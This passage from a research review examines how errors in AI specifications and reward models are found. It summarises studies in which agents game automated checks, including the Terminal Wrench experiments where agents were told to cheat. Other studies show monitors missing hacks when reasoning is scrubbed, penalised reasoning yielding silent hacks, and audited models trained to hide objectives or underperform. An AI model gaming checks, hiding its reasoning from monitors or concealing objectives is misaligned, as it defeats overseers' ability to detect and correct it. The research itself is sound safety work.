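As in Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation, whether an error shows up can also depend on the agent. In *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026), the faulty specifications were automatic checks on computing tasks. The researchers told AI agents to look for ways of passing the checks without doing the work on 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks, and the agents succeeded in 331 of them. On these 331 tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated successfully in 69% of its runs, GPT-5.4 in 61% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 45%. Claude solved the task properly in another 42% of its runs, even though it had been told to cheat.

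An error in a specification can go undiscovered when the agent behaves well. The benchmarks had been public for some time, and about one check in six was faulty. An experiment on the care robot should therefore train each watched agent with the same method for the same length of time, and report how many of the planted errors changed the agent's behaviour.

### Behaviour that nobody flags

Bercovich and colleagues also tested whether an observer, GPT-5.4, could spot the cheating. It gave each of 3,632 successful hacks and 2,352 honest runs a suspicion score between 0 and 1. It saw every hack in three versions: complete, with the agent's reasoning rewritten to remove any mention of hacking, and with no reasoning at all. The researchers set the suspicion threshold so that the observer wrongly flagged 5% of the honest runs. The last column below converts the results to the sensitivity measure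 $d'$.

| What the observer saw of each hack | Hacks flagged | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning and actions | 82% | 2.57 |
| Reasoning without mentions of hacking, and actions | 62% | 1.95 |
| Actions only | 44% | 1.49 |

Even a 5% false-alarm rate could be too high, because hacks may be much rarer than they were in this test. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs are hacks. An observer who sees only actions would flag 44 of the hacks and 495 of the 9,900 honest runs, so about eleven of every twelve flags would be wrong. People who investigate those flags by hand would probably stop taking them seriously.

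These rates are for single runs, and an error in a specification can affect many runs. If the observer had an independent 44% chance of flagging each run, five runs would give a 94% chance of flagging at least one. The real chance is probably lower, because an agent that exploits the same error in the same way will tend to fool the same observer each time. An independent 5% chance of a false alarm on each honest run would also give a 23% chance of at least one false alarm over five runs.

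The 82% may overstate how often errors in values would be caught. The agents had instructions to cheat and often wrote about doing so. A care robot that does not call for a confused patient because A3 is missing has no cheating to write about, since it does exactly what its arguments require. The closest match in Terminal Wrench is a category of hacks that satisfy the letter of the task but violate its intent. Removing mentions of hacking from the reasoning reduced detection of these hacks more than it did for most other categories.

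*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduces a harder test. Its dataset, TRACE, has 517 conversations between a programmer and a coding agent, averaging 26 turns, and 249 of them contain no reward hacking. An AI model wrote the conversations with instructions to make the hacks subtle, and three software engineers checked them. The best detector, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when given one conversation at a time and 63% when given several to compare.

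Deshpande and colleagues call this score a detection rate, but it is the average of two F1 scores, one for hacked conversations and one for honest ones. A coin toss would score about 50%. On a set with TRACE's mix of hacked and honest conversations, a detector that never raised a false alarm but caught only about one hack in eight would score 45%. Claude Opus 4.5, for one, behaved somewhat like this. It was always right when it reported a hack, but it missed most of them.

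The detectors often treated a conversation as honest because the programmer had accepted the result, or because the agent had openly admitted to a shortcut. An observer on a ward could easily make the same mistake if the nurses seem content with a robot that rarely disturbs the clinician. The detectors were also much better at recognising tampering with tests than at recognising hacks that depend on what somebody meant, although Deshpande and colleagues found that people recognised both kinds well.

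Comparing early and late outputs also helped in CHERRL. An observer that judged the training outputs one step at a time missed the exploitation in all three exploited health runs, and showing it the scores did not help. AI agents that could go back and compare outputs noticed the exploitation in all six exploited runs, although some were far off about when it began. The published comparison covers only exploited runs, so it gives no false-alarm rate. People watching the care robot could likewise compare recordings from early and late in training. Late recordings alone would be less useful because the robot would make the same mistake in all of them, leaving viewers nothing to contrast it with.

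*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging results. It combines eleven public datasets and tests six inexpensive language models on 5,021 examples from six of those datasets. The best model had an AUROC of 0.962, which means that it gave a random hack a higher suspicion score than a random honest example about 96% of the time. At the ordinary threshold, it flagged only 3.5% of honest examples, while GPT-5 Nano flagged 35%.

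The four strongest models with complete results did worse than their averages on two datasets, one of them TRACE, that consist of long runs in which an agent uses tools over many turns. They were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on these than on the other datasets, and the share of hacks they caught was about 25 to 28 points lower. The datasets also differ in their tasks and in how people labelled them, so the length of the runs may not be the cause. But the work of a robot on a ward is more like these long runs than like a short answer to a question.

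Quan and colleagues also found that reasoning does not always help the observer. Removing it lowered one model's AUROC from 0.977 to 0.950 but raised a smaller model's from 0.779 to 0.849. Extra training on known hacks did not always help either. When the researchers trained the smaller model on five datasets and tested it on the sixth, its AUROC rose for five of the six held-out datasets and fell by 0.140 for the other. An observer's performance on familiar errors is therefore a weak guide to its performance on new ones.

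Training can also remove the evidence that observers rely on. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small experimental run in which a penalty on hacking reached the model's written reasoning. According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the run, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

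If the signs in the solutions are a fair measure of how much the model hacked, silent hacks roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46 for every 100 hacks at the start. In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, so penalising the reasoning probably caused the increase in silent hacks. Penalising suspicious reasoning may therefore move an observer from the first row of the Terminal Wrench table towards the last.

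### Tracing the goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is one of the few full published accounts of how an organisation traced odd behaviour to a reward. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began to check the model's verbal habits. A safety researcher who had run into a few goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. They found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and the use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not look especially alarming at the time.

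A few months later, with GPT-5.4, staff and users noticed a much bigger increase in mentions of goblins. This time the analysts looked at which users were seeing them. ChatGPT let users choose its personality, and one option, "Nerdy", had instructions to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Per response, it mentioned them about 78 times as often as the rest of ChatGPT.

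The instructions to be playful could explain some of this but not why the habit kept growing from model to model, so OpenAI's staff examined the training. They used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs on the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to the outputs with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets.

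Goblins also appeared in ordinary responses, where this reward had never applied. OpenAI staff tracked goblin mentions during training with and without the Nerdy instructions and found that both rose by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI gives a plausible explanation for this spread. The company reused some of the model's outputs as examples for later training, and some of those outputs contained goblins, which made the model more likely to produce them. A search of the training examples for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It also found mentions of frogs, but most of those were legitimate.

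OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. It published the cause on 29 April, more than five months after the first measurement. By then GPT-5.5 had begun training on the contaminated data, and it had the same habit. OpenAI had to instruct the model in Codex not to talk about goblins.

OpenAI had several advantages in tracing this error. "Goblin" is a rare word that a program can count, most of the mentions came from one small group of responses, and the company could examine the suspect reward separately from its other rewards. A care robot's failure to call a clinician offers none of these advantages, because not calling is often right. Someone would first have to notice that the patients were confused, then work out whether the robot had failed to recognise confusion, had not finished learning, or had followed a faulty set of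 arguments.

The decisive step in the investigation was a kind of inspection, in which the staff compared the reward's scores for outputs with and without creatures. They could have made that comparison before training any model, but nobody would have thought to test for goblins without first seeing the model's behaviour. An experiment that gives reviewers a short list of planted errors could easily miss this advantage of watching behaviour.

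### Multiplying the rates

No study seems to have measured how often people who flag odd behaviour go on to find its cause. OpenAI's account is not a sound basis for estimating this rate, because companies are more likely to publish the investigations that succeed. If one assumes that people find the cause half the time, the figures for the other two steps give a rough estimate of how often all three steps succeed.

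| Observer sees | Exploited | Flagged | Traced (assumed) | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and actions | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 31% |
| Actions only | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 17% |

These products are illustrations, not forecasts. The first rate counts errors and comes from a small language model that CHERRL trained with biased judges. The second counts runs and comes from much stronger agents that were told to cheat.

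Multiplying average rates from separate studies can also give the wrong result when some errors are easier than others at every step. Suppose that half of all errors are blatant, with a 90% chance of being exploited and, if exploited, a 90% chance of being flagged by an observer. The other half are subtle, with a 30% chance of each. The average chance is 60% at both steps, and multiplying the two gives 36%. Observers would actually flag 45% of errors, because the errors that agents exploit are mostly blatant. CHERRL's early, harmless-looking errors suggest that easily exploited errors could instead be harder to notice, which would make the simple product too high. An experimenter can avoid the problem by following the same planted errors through all three steps and counting how many remain after each one.

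### Repairs that uncover more errors

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tested how well errors can be repaired once they are caught. They trained a language model to act as a counsellor, using a reward model trained on the preferences of clinical psychologists. The reward kept rising during training, but the score on an independent counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and then fell to about 3.39. The share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. In a second experiment, on creative writing, almost every story eventually contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

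The researchers then used another language model to monitor the training. Every five steps, it read 32 outputs with their scores, looked for undesirable patterns that the reward model seemed to score highly, and could propose a penalty for one of them. It found 20 such patterns in the counselling task. The benchmark score late in training was 3.84 with the penalties and 3.39 without them.

Next they tried to repair the reward model itself. They collected about 15,000 pairs of replies in which the better reply had none of the 20 patterns and the worse one had at least one, added them to the roughly 30,000 original training examples, and retrained the reward model. When they trained a policy on the new reward model, the benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. The policy was exploiting other weaknesses, and its undesirable patterns were mostly different from the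 first set.

The repair apparently fixed many of the visible errors but left others that the first policy did not need to exploit. The number of errors found in one training run is therefore a poor guide to how many remain. Accuracy on held-out preferences, the usual test of a reward model, did not reveal the remaining errors either. It was 78.48% before the repair and 78.61% after. Baldo and colleagues tried only one repair on one task, so other methods might leave fewer errors. Nobody had a list of the true errors to check the findings against, and some of the 20 patterns, such as beginning a reply with "Okay", are bad only when they are too frequent.

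An experiment that scores repair could include a second round, in which the experimenter trains a new agent on the specification the reviewers repaired and looks for further errors. This would show whether written arguments also yield new errors after each repair, which we can't learn from Baldo and colleagues' experiment.

### Agents that exploit written exceptions

Agents can exploit explicit specifications too. Alcaraz, who helped develop AJAR, found an example while testing a system in which arguments determine whether a norm applies. A taxi on a small grid had to collect a passenger and drive to a building. One norm forbade speeding, but an argument that the taxi was late could defeat it. This argument applied in the evening if the taxi had a passenger.

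In the first version of the test, the taxi lost one point per step, or half a point if it drove fast, and it learned to do its job without breaking any norms. In the second version, it lost no points for steps taken while empty, so it learned to wait until evening, when it was allowed to speed, before picking up its passenger. It earned 140.5 points, the most possible without a violation. By the thesis's figures, waiting added only about 4.5 points.

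Alcaraz calls this *norm avoidance*. An agent avoids a norm if it brings about an exception and then uses it, unless it had a legitimate reason for doing what triggered the exception. It also avoids a norm if it uses an exception that arose by itself when it could have reached its goal while complying. Some people did this during the Covid lockdowns by adopting dogs so that they would be allowed out for walks.

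Counting violations would never reveal the problem, because there were none. Somebody had to watch the taxi and find it odd that it was standing still. The arguments were the same in both versions of the test, so the error was present in both, but it affected the taxi's behaviour only when there was no penalty for waiting. A reader of the arguments might have found it by asking whether the taxi could make itself late, but there is nothing in the text to suggest that question.

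The care robot's arguments have the same weakness. Suppose the home also rewards the robot for every dose patients take, and clinicians are good at persuading people. The robot must accept a lucid patient's refusal, but it may call a clinician if a confused patient refuses. It could therefore learn to bring the medicine in the middle of the night, when patients are confused from being woken. A3 would apply, the robot would call a clinician, and every decision would follow from the arguments as written. A reviewer who tested the specification with one lucid patient and one confused patient would find the right answer in both cases.

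Alcaraz tested remedies on six small examples. The table shows what an agent does if it cares only about reward.

| Situation | What the agent does | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| The road is blocked and there is no other route | Drives on the pavement | Yes |
| The road is blocked but a longer route exists | Drives on the pavement | No |
| A household may buy extra energy only if it has used less than its best amount from a shared supply | Uses the best amount and buys more anyway | No |
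| The same, but using less also lets the household share with its neighbours | Buys more anyway | No |
| A tram may speed only if it is late | Waits for more passengers, then speeds | No |
| The same, at a busy stop where waiting serves more people | Speeds without being late | No |

The agent is right in one of six cases, but this result doesn't measure how often it avoids norms. In three of the five failures, it simply breaks the norm. It creates its own excuse only in the tram case, where it waits and then speeds.

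The remedies give the agent several aims in strict order. The simplest one is

$$Q_V \succ Q_{C\dagger} \succ Q_R,$$

where each $Q$ is an estimate of what will follow from an action. The agent first keeps the actions with the fewest expected violations ($Q_V$). Among these, it keeps the ones that least involve ignoring a norm after bringing about the exception itself ($Q_{C\dagger}$). Only then does it maximise reward ($Q_R$). The agent counts as responsible for an exception if some other available action would have made it less likely.

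This remedy produced the right behaviour in four of the six examples. It failed to send the car along the longer route, because the agent had not caused the blockage. A second version, which also prefers the most compliant way of reaching a goal, got five right. A third version got all six right by allowing for an agent with a legitimate second goal, so a household that had shared energy with its neighbours could still buy more later. Alcaraz designed both the examples and the remedies and decided which behaviour was right, and the examples involve no randomness. The remedies may do worse where an agent's motives are harder to separate.

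They also change how the agent learns instead of correcting its arguments. In the taxi example, a designer could add an argument that the taxi chose to be late, which attacks the argument that it is late. That would fix this exception once somebody had seen the taxi exploit it, but other exceptions would need their own arguments.

### Stress tests of written principles

Companies that train language models on written principles can look for errors by watching how the models behave under pressure. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, cited earlier for its figures on how far AI judges disagree about OpenAI's specification, reports a large search of this kind. Zhang and co-authors started from a list of 3,307 values, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had AI models write requests that force a choice between the values in each pair. In one request, a user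 who is about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve IT costs.

Twelve models answered the requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each of the two values. The disagreement among a set of models $M$ on a request $x$ is

$$D(x,M) = \max_{v\in\{v_1,v_2\}} \text{SD}\big(\{r_i^{v}\}_{i\in M}\big),$$

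where $r_i^v$ is model $i$'s score for value $v$ and SD is the standard deviation. For example, if five models score 5, 5, 3, 1 and 1 for one value, their standard deviation is about 1.8. Zhang and co-authors treated anything from 1.5 upwards as high disagreement. More than 70,000 of some 300,000 requests divided most of the models substantially.

Disagreement between models was a useful sign of problems in the specification. The researchers checked the answers of five OpenAI models against the company's own principles, using a majority vote of three AI judges. All five models failed this check on 9.7% of requests when they disagreed strongly with one another, compared with 0.7% when they disagreed little. If five different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that satisfies them. In such cases, the researchers found some principles that contradicted each other and others that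 were ambiguous. In other cases, very different answers all passed, which suggests that the principles gave too little guidance.

The stress test covers all three steps of the chain, since the requests provoke the behaviour, disagreement flags it, and people trace it by reading the principles. Tracing is easier than it was for the goblins because the specification is a text and the judges cite particular principles in their reasons. But the result depends heavily on the judges. When a single judge's objection was enough to count an answer as faulty, the share of strongly disputed requests on which all five models failed rose from 9.7% to 49.4%. The study also had no answer key, so we can't tell what proportion of the specification's errors it found.

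The method finds conflicts and ambiguities because models can resolve them differently. It is much less suited to finding unambiguous errors. If five care robots all learned from arguments in which A3 is labelled "safety", they would all leave confused patients without a call, and their disagreement would be zero. A VAF with a complete ordering resolves nearly every conflict, so robots that learn from it properly will rarely disagree, even when it resolves a conflict wrongly.

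## Errors found by examining the reward model

Anyone with access to a reward model can use it to score situations, though nobody can read it like a list of arguments. These queries take little compute and don't require a trained agent. They can also cover situations that no agent has met, so they can expose latent errors. For a fair comparison, the reward model's reviewers need tools as good as the program that computes the accepted sets for readers of arguments.

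### Changing one thing at a time

The basic tool compares two inputs that differ in a single respect. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, apply it to a reward model for chatbots. They take an answer, have a language model rewrite it as lightly as possible so that it gains some attribute, such as bold text, and see how the score changes. The *bias strength* of a reward model $R$ towards an attribute $A$ is the average change over many prompts $x$ and pairs of answers $i$:

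$$R(A) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{i}\big[R(x, y^{i}_{A=1}) - R(x, y^{i}_{A=0})\big].$$

A positive $R(A)$ isn't necessarily an error, because the attribute may improve the answer. So the researchers also show the pairs to a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and calculate $J(A)$, the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the version with the attribute. They call the attribute a bias if $R(A) > 0$ and $J(A) < 0.5$, meaning the reward model favours it but the judge does not.

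The care robot needs a slightly different comparison. Confusion belongs to the patient's situation, not to the robot's response, and training on choices between two actions in the same situation doesn't put scores from different situations on a common scale. A tester should therefore compare gaps: the score for calling minus the score for not calling, first for a lucid patient and then for a confused one. For reward models trained as matched pairs, with the preferred action winning 95% of the time, the gaps should be roughly these:

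| Reward model | Gap, lucid patient | Gap, confused patient |
|---|---|---|
| As intended | −2.94 | 2.94 |
| A3 deleted | −2.94 | −2.94 |
| A3 labelled "safety" | −2.94 | −0.85 |
| Safety ranked above autonomy | 2.94 | 2.94 |

Four scores are enough to tell these models apart, including the two errors that lead to the same decisions. But a tester who never thinks of confusion has no reason to ask for those scores, just as a reader who never thinks of it won't notice that A3 is missing. Whether testers find such errors therefore depends largely on where they get their ideas for tests.

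One way to find errors in a reward model is to test for those already known in other reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, four of them at or near the state of the art. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began "I'm not entirely sure". When the same hedge preceded a correct answer, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. All five were also sycophantic, favoring a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time on questions they could otherwise answer correctly. Scores also depended on the order of the answer options and, weakly on average, on how closely an answer resembled the style of particular language models.

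Length bias had partly reversed across the five models. The oldest favoured long answers, while several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that bias, sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Fein and colleagues reduced the length, uncertainty and position biases by removing a single direction from the model's internal activity. This method did not work well for sycophancy, because reducing agreement with mistaken users also reduced agreement with users who were right, or caused other problems.

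A tester with this list would probably vary the politeness of a refusal and so find the planted error about polite patients. The experimenter should also give the list to readers of arguments and plant some errors that are not on it.

### Searching for errors nobody has suggested

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy wanted to find biases without a list. They wrote 20 topics, such as requests for a how-to guide, and had language models generate user prompts for each. Their search then went through these steps for every topic:

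1. Six open language models answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. Another language model looks at answers to the same prompt, sorted by score, and suggests attributes that are more common among the high-scoring ones. Its instructions don't mention reward model biases, so that it won't just repeat the well-known ones.
3. The program measures $R(A)$ and $J(A)$ for each suggestion and keeps those that best combine a high reward with low approval from the judge.
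4. A language model writes variations on the survivors, and the program tests them in turn. After five rounds of testing, it has considered 320 candidates.
5. The researchers test the finalists on new prompts, with three different models doing the rewriting, and remove duplicates and anything that people would not find undesirable.

The search can find errors that a person might not think to look for. On questions about politics, one sampled answer happened to contain a typing error, which prompted a test of whether misspellings raised the reward model's score. They lowered it by 0.40 on average, and a variation with repeated words lowered it by 0.76. The next variation, extra spaces between words, raised the score by 0.91. The search ended with triple spaces between words, which raised the score by 0.41 although the judge almost never preferred them. The reward model, Skywork-V2-8B, was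 at the time top of the leaderboard for *RewardBench 2* (2025), a standard test of how well reward models recognise better answers.

The search produced 17 candidate biases, from 7 of the 20 topics. On a final set of prompts not used in the search, 10 of the 17 passed a strict statistical test for both the reward model and the judge. One candidate was a preference for invented quotations from officials in answers about made-up events. In a broader follow-up test, subtle false details about such events raised the reward model's score by 2.52 on average, which corresponds to a 93% chance of being preferred in a Bradley–Terry model. The judge preferred the answers with false details only 16% of the time.

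Whether each of the 17 candidates counts as an error depends on the judge model. Some developers would want a model to do two of the things on the list, which are suggesting that a distressed conspiracy theorist speak to a mental health professional and adding a short checklist for reporting wrongdoing to the police. For the care robot, the experimenter can check candidates against the list of intended decisions instead, so that whether a reviewer has found an error doesn't depend on another model's judgment.

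The ten confirmed biases don't show how many the search missed. To investigate this, Wang and colleagues planted three biases, which favored answers that open with a word like "Sure", answers with section headers, and answers with lists. They added a fixed bonus to the reward whenever the attribute was present, subtracted the same amount from a second copy of the reward that stood in for the judge, and added random noise to both. They then checked whether the first round of suggestions included the planted attribute. It often did, even when the bonus was small compared with the noise. How common the attribute was in the sampled answers mattered more. The search did best when a fair number of answers had the attribute and a fair number did not.

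This test covers only the suggestion step, not the whole search, and it used ten trials per condition, so even ten successes would be compatible with a true rate as low as 72%. But it makes sense that the results depend on how common an attribute is, and this matters for the care robot. If the sampled cases include no confused patients, the suggestion step can't use them to identify that confusion is handled badly. Later rounds of variation might find the problem by chance, as they did with triple spaces. In CHERRL, some policies also failed to exploit planted biases because the relevant features were rare, so both the search and an observer of the trained agent can miss a rare feature.

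*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to explain why a reward model scored one answer above another. It tests each explanation twice, by adding the supposed cause to the lower-scoring answer and by removing it from the higher-scoring one. For the best explainer on each of three reward models, 41% to 48% of explanations passed both tests, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o without special training. Because even the best explainers failed at least one test more than half the time, a reviewer who uses such a tool should check its explanations before reporting an error.

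The researchers used explanations of 50 pairs to identify six candidate biases in one reward model, including padding and unnecessarily formal language. They then retrained the model on examples in which the worse answer had one of these features. Its score on a test of resistance to reward hacking rose from 70.2 to 78.7. Retraining on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2, so most of the improvement did not depend on knowing the biases.

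### Turning a reward model into a rubric

A team at OpenAI has tried to give reviewers something they can read. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, describe ARGO, a method that searches for a written rubric whose verdicts match those of a reward model. A language model acts as judge. It reads the rubric and two answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, to a prompt $x$, and gives a probability that the first is better. ARGO looks for the rubric that minimises the average difference between this probability and the reward model's:

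$$\min_{\text{rubric}}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\,p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}\,\right].$$

Here $p$ is the reward model's probability that $y_1$ is better, $q$ is the judge's, and the average is over the training pairs. The expression in brackets is the KL divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal. Suppose the care robot's reward model gives a probability of 0.82 that calling is better for a confused patient. A rubric that leads the judge to give 0.70 has a divergence of 0.04 on that pair, while one that leads it to give 0.30 has a divergence of 0.58. ARGO therefore penalises a reversed verdict much more than a small difference in confidence.

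A second language model writes the rubrics. In each round, it produces several candidates, the judge applies them to a set of training pairs, and reinforcement learning makes the second model more likely to write rubrics like the best ones. The program also rewrites the instructions for the next round based on what worked.

Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to two reward models, one trained on the choices of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other on those of experts who knew OpenAI's policies. The rubric for the first model ranked relevance and concrete results above accuracy, and described concrete results as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". It also favoured answers that accept the user's premise and sound confident. The rubric for the experts' model put more weight on accuracy and on following instructions, and penalised invented details. A third reward model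 scored the appearance of web pages, and its rubric ranked layout above whether the page worked. In one comparison, this model gave the better-looking page a higher score even though its buttons were broken.

A value ordering would state these kinds of priorities outright, and a reviewer can find them in the rubric without having thought of them first. But the rubric only approximates the reward model. For the reward model of ordinary users, the rubrics chose the same answer as the model on about 76% of new pairs, roughly halfway between chance (50%) and perfect agreement. Rubrics that ARGO trained directly on people's choices reached only about 64%, probably because the reward model smooths out some of the noise in those choices.

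A serious error could lie in the 24% of pairs on which the rubric and the reward model disagree. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 pairs concern confused patients, and that the reward model gets all 50 wrong because of the error that corresponds to a missing A3. A rubric could get those 50 right, disagree with the reward model on another 190, and still reach 76% agreement. A reader would find sensible instructions about confused patients in the rubric and approve a reward model that does not follow them. A rubric may also contain mistakes that the reward model does not, which would cause false alarms.

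If developers keep training agents on the reward model, the rubric is only a fallible explanation of it, and errors can go unnoticed wherever the two disagree. If they instead train agents on scores from a judge model that applies the rubric, the rubric becomes part of the new specification. This removes errors that existed only in the old reward model, but also anything it had learned correctly that the rubric left out. The rubric's text still doesn't fully determine the score. The later rubrics for the expert population dropped most of their explicit weights and left the balancing of criteria to the judge, so some of the value ordering moved from the text into another neural network.

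Arguments and reward models are therefore only partly interchangeable. An experimenter can turn a small set of arguments into a reward model and retrain it until both lead to the same decisions in every kind of situation. A rubric derived from a reward model can show the model's general tendencies but can't rule out a particular error. Sodhi and colleagues also leave open whether editing a criterion in a rubric reliably changes the behaviour of an agent trained on it. A study could test the conversion to rubrics by running ARGO on the sound and faulty reward models of a matched pair and checking whether the planted error appears in only one of the rubrics. In the main comparison, reviewers could use a rubric to find possible errors and then check each one by querying the reward model.

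### Blind audits of language models

Researchers have run experiments in which auditors look for something that others have planted. In the best known, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and co-authors trained a language model on 52 false claims about what reward models prefer, such as that recipes score higher if they include chocolate, even where it is inappropriate. They then trained the model to hide what it had learned. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams of auditors detected the hidden objective without knowing beforehand what it was.

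*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) notes that even tens of hours of work were not enough for every team. It also describes another game, from 2025, in which auditors examined three sound models and two that deliberately underperformed on certain tasks. Including the sound models made it possible to see false alarms. The auditors classified only one of the five models correctly.

Human auditors can't repeat an auditing game once they know the answer, so AuditBench uses an AI agent as the auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, inventing citations and a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing it. They also used two methods of training the models not to confess, which gave 56 models. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16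 times with each set of tools and ended each investigation with ten guesses about the behaviour. Another model judged whether any guess was right.

| What the auditor could use | Behaviours identified |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus a tool that samples many continuations of raw text | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus a tool that has the model write the user's side | 53.2% |
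| Conversation, plus steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The way the researchers planted a behaviour affected the auditor's success about as much as the tools did. Averaged across tools, the auditor succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2% on the hardest. A study of reward models that planted errors in only one way could therefore greatly overestimate or underestimate how easy errors are to find.

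Tools that produced good evidence did not always help the auditor. In two thirds of the runs that offered a simple text-completion tool, the auditor never used it, though a version that generated many inputs automatically was the most successful tool. Summaries of earlier test conversations lowered the success rate to 30.9%, partly because the auditor pursued the suspicions they raised instead of exploring independently. Reviewers of reward models should therefore practise with their tools before the experiment, and the experimenter should measure which errors reviewers catch with a tool rather than whether its output contains the right clue.

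Allowing ten guesses also makes the test easier, since a reviewer who may list ten possible faults in the care robot will probably include confusion. AuditBench has no equivalent of a false-alarm rate, because every model has a planted behaviour and wrong guesses carry no penalty.

Comparing a model with an earlier version of itself can make an audit much easier. Kocher and colleagues ran an open replication of the model from the 2025 game and its earlier version on ordinary web text, and compared the scores each gave to possible next words. Among the words whose scores had risen most consistently were "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language mentioned in one of the 52 claims. The method found words related to at least a third of the claims without any targeted questions. In the care-robot experiment, reviewers should not have access to the sound reward model from which the experimenter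 made the faulty one, because few developers have an error-free version to compare with and the differences between the two would reveal the planted error.

All these audits concern trained language models, so their success rates aren't estimates for reward models. A language model can describe its own behaviour or conceal it. The usual kind of reward model only returns a number, so it gives an auditor no account of its behaviour, true or false. The auditor can also have it score any answer, whereas an auditor of a language model has to get the model to produce the behaviour.

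### When the same repair helps one agent and harms another

Developers who find a bias usually want to correct it. They might subtract points for length, then check that the reward model now ranks a standard set of answers correctly. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, prove that such a check can't always show whether the correction will help. Four training runs can have the same reward model, correction, test cases and true reward, and match on every possible score on the test cases, but still produce different results because they start from different policies. The correction improves the agent in the first run, improves it but also shifts another unwanted feature in the second, shifts another unwanted feature without improving the agent in the third, and makes the agent worse in the fourth. This holds even if the testers know the true reward of every test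 case.

The reason is that training doesn't start from nothing. In the usual method for language models, a penalty keeps the trained policy close to the starting policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Answers that the starting policy often gives have a head start.

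In another example, the care robot writes messages to the clinician. A short, accurate message is worth 1, a long one 0.5, and a short, overconfident one 0. The reward model mistakenly gives 2 to long messages and 1 to both kinds of short message. A correction lowers the score for long messages to 0, and $\beta$ is 1. Two robots start out writing long messages 40% of the time but differ in the short ones they write.

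| Starting mix of short messages | Average true value without the correction | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 50% accurate, 10% overconfident | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| 10% accurate, 50% overconfident | 0.38 | 0.23 |

The correction makes both robots write fewer long messages. The first robot replaces them mostly with accurate messages and the second mostly with overconfident ones, because the reward model still doesn't distinguish accurate messages from overconfident ones. A test that scored one message of each kind would give the same result for both robots.

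Lamparth and colleagues observed something similar in a real model. They trained a small language model with Skywork-V2-8B, the reward model that favoured triple spaces, and subtracted points for each token in an answer. With the largest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have considered the penalty a success. The researchers also surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases. None contained enough evidence to show that a correction had removed one bias without shifting another.

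The theorem shows only that fixed tests can fail. How informative they are in practice depends on how the reward model is used. *RewardBench 2* reports that its scores strongly predict how well a reward model picks the best of several finished answers. It finds that training results also depend on whether the reward model and the policy come from the same base model. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) finds that accuracy on the same benchmark is a poor guide to which reward model trains the better policy, and that the correlation is negative.

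More hopefully, Lamparth and colleagues also prove that testers can distinguish the four outcomes if they examine the policies trained with and without the correction, and measure both the true reward and every other unwanted feature on a list. This requires training agents, which is a difficulty for the inspection condition. The same difficulty applies to arguments, because the theorem covers any numerical reward, including one computed from arguments. If the care robot can only call or not call, always takes the action with the higher score, and can't influence which situations arise, checking every situation on the experimenter's list is enough to score a repair. That check is no longer enough if the robot can create new situations, for example by waking patients at night to make them confused.

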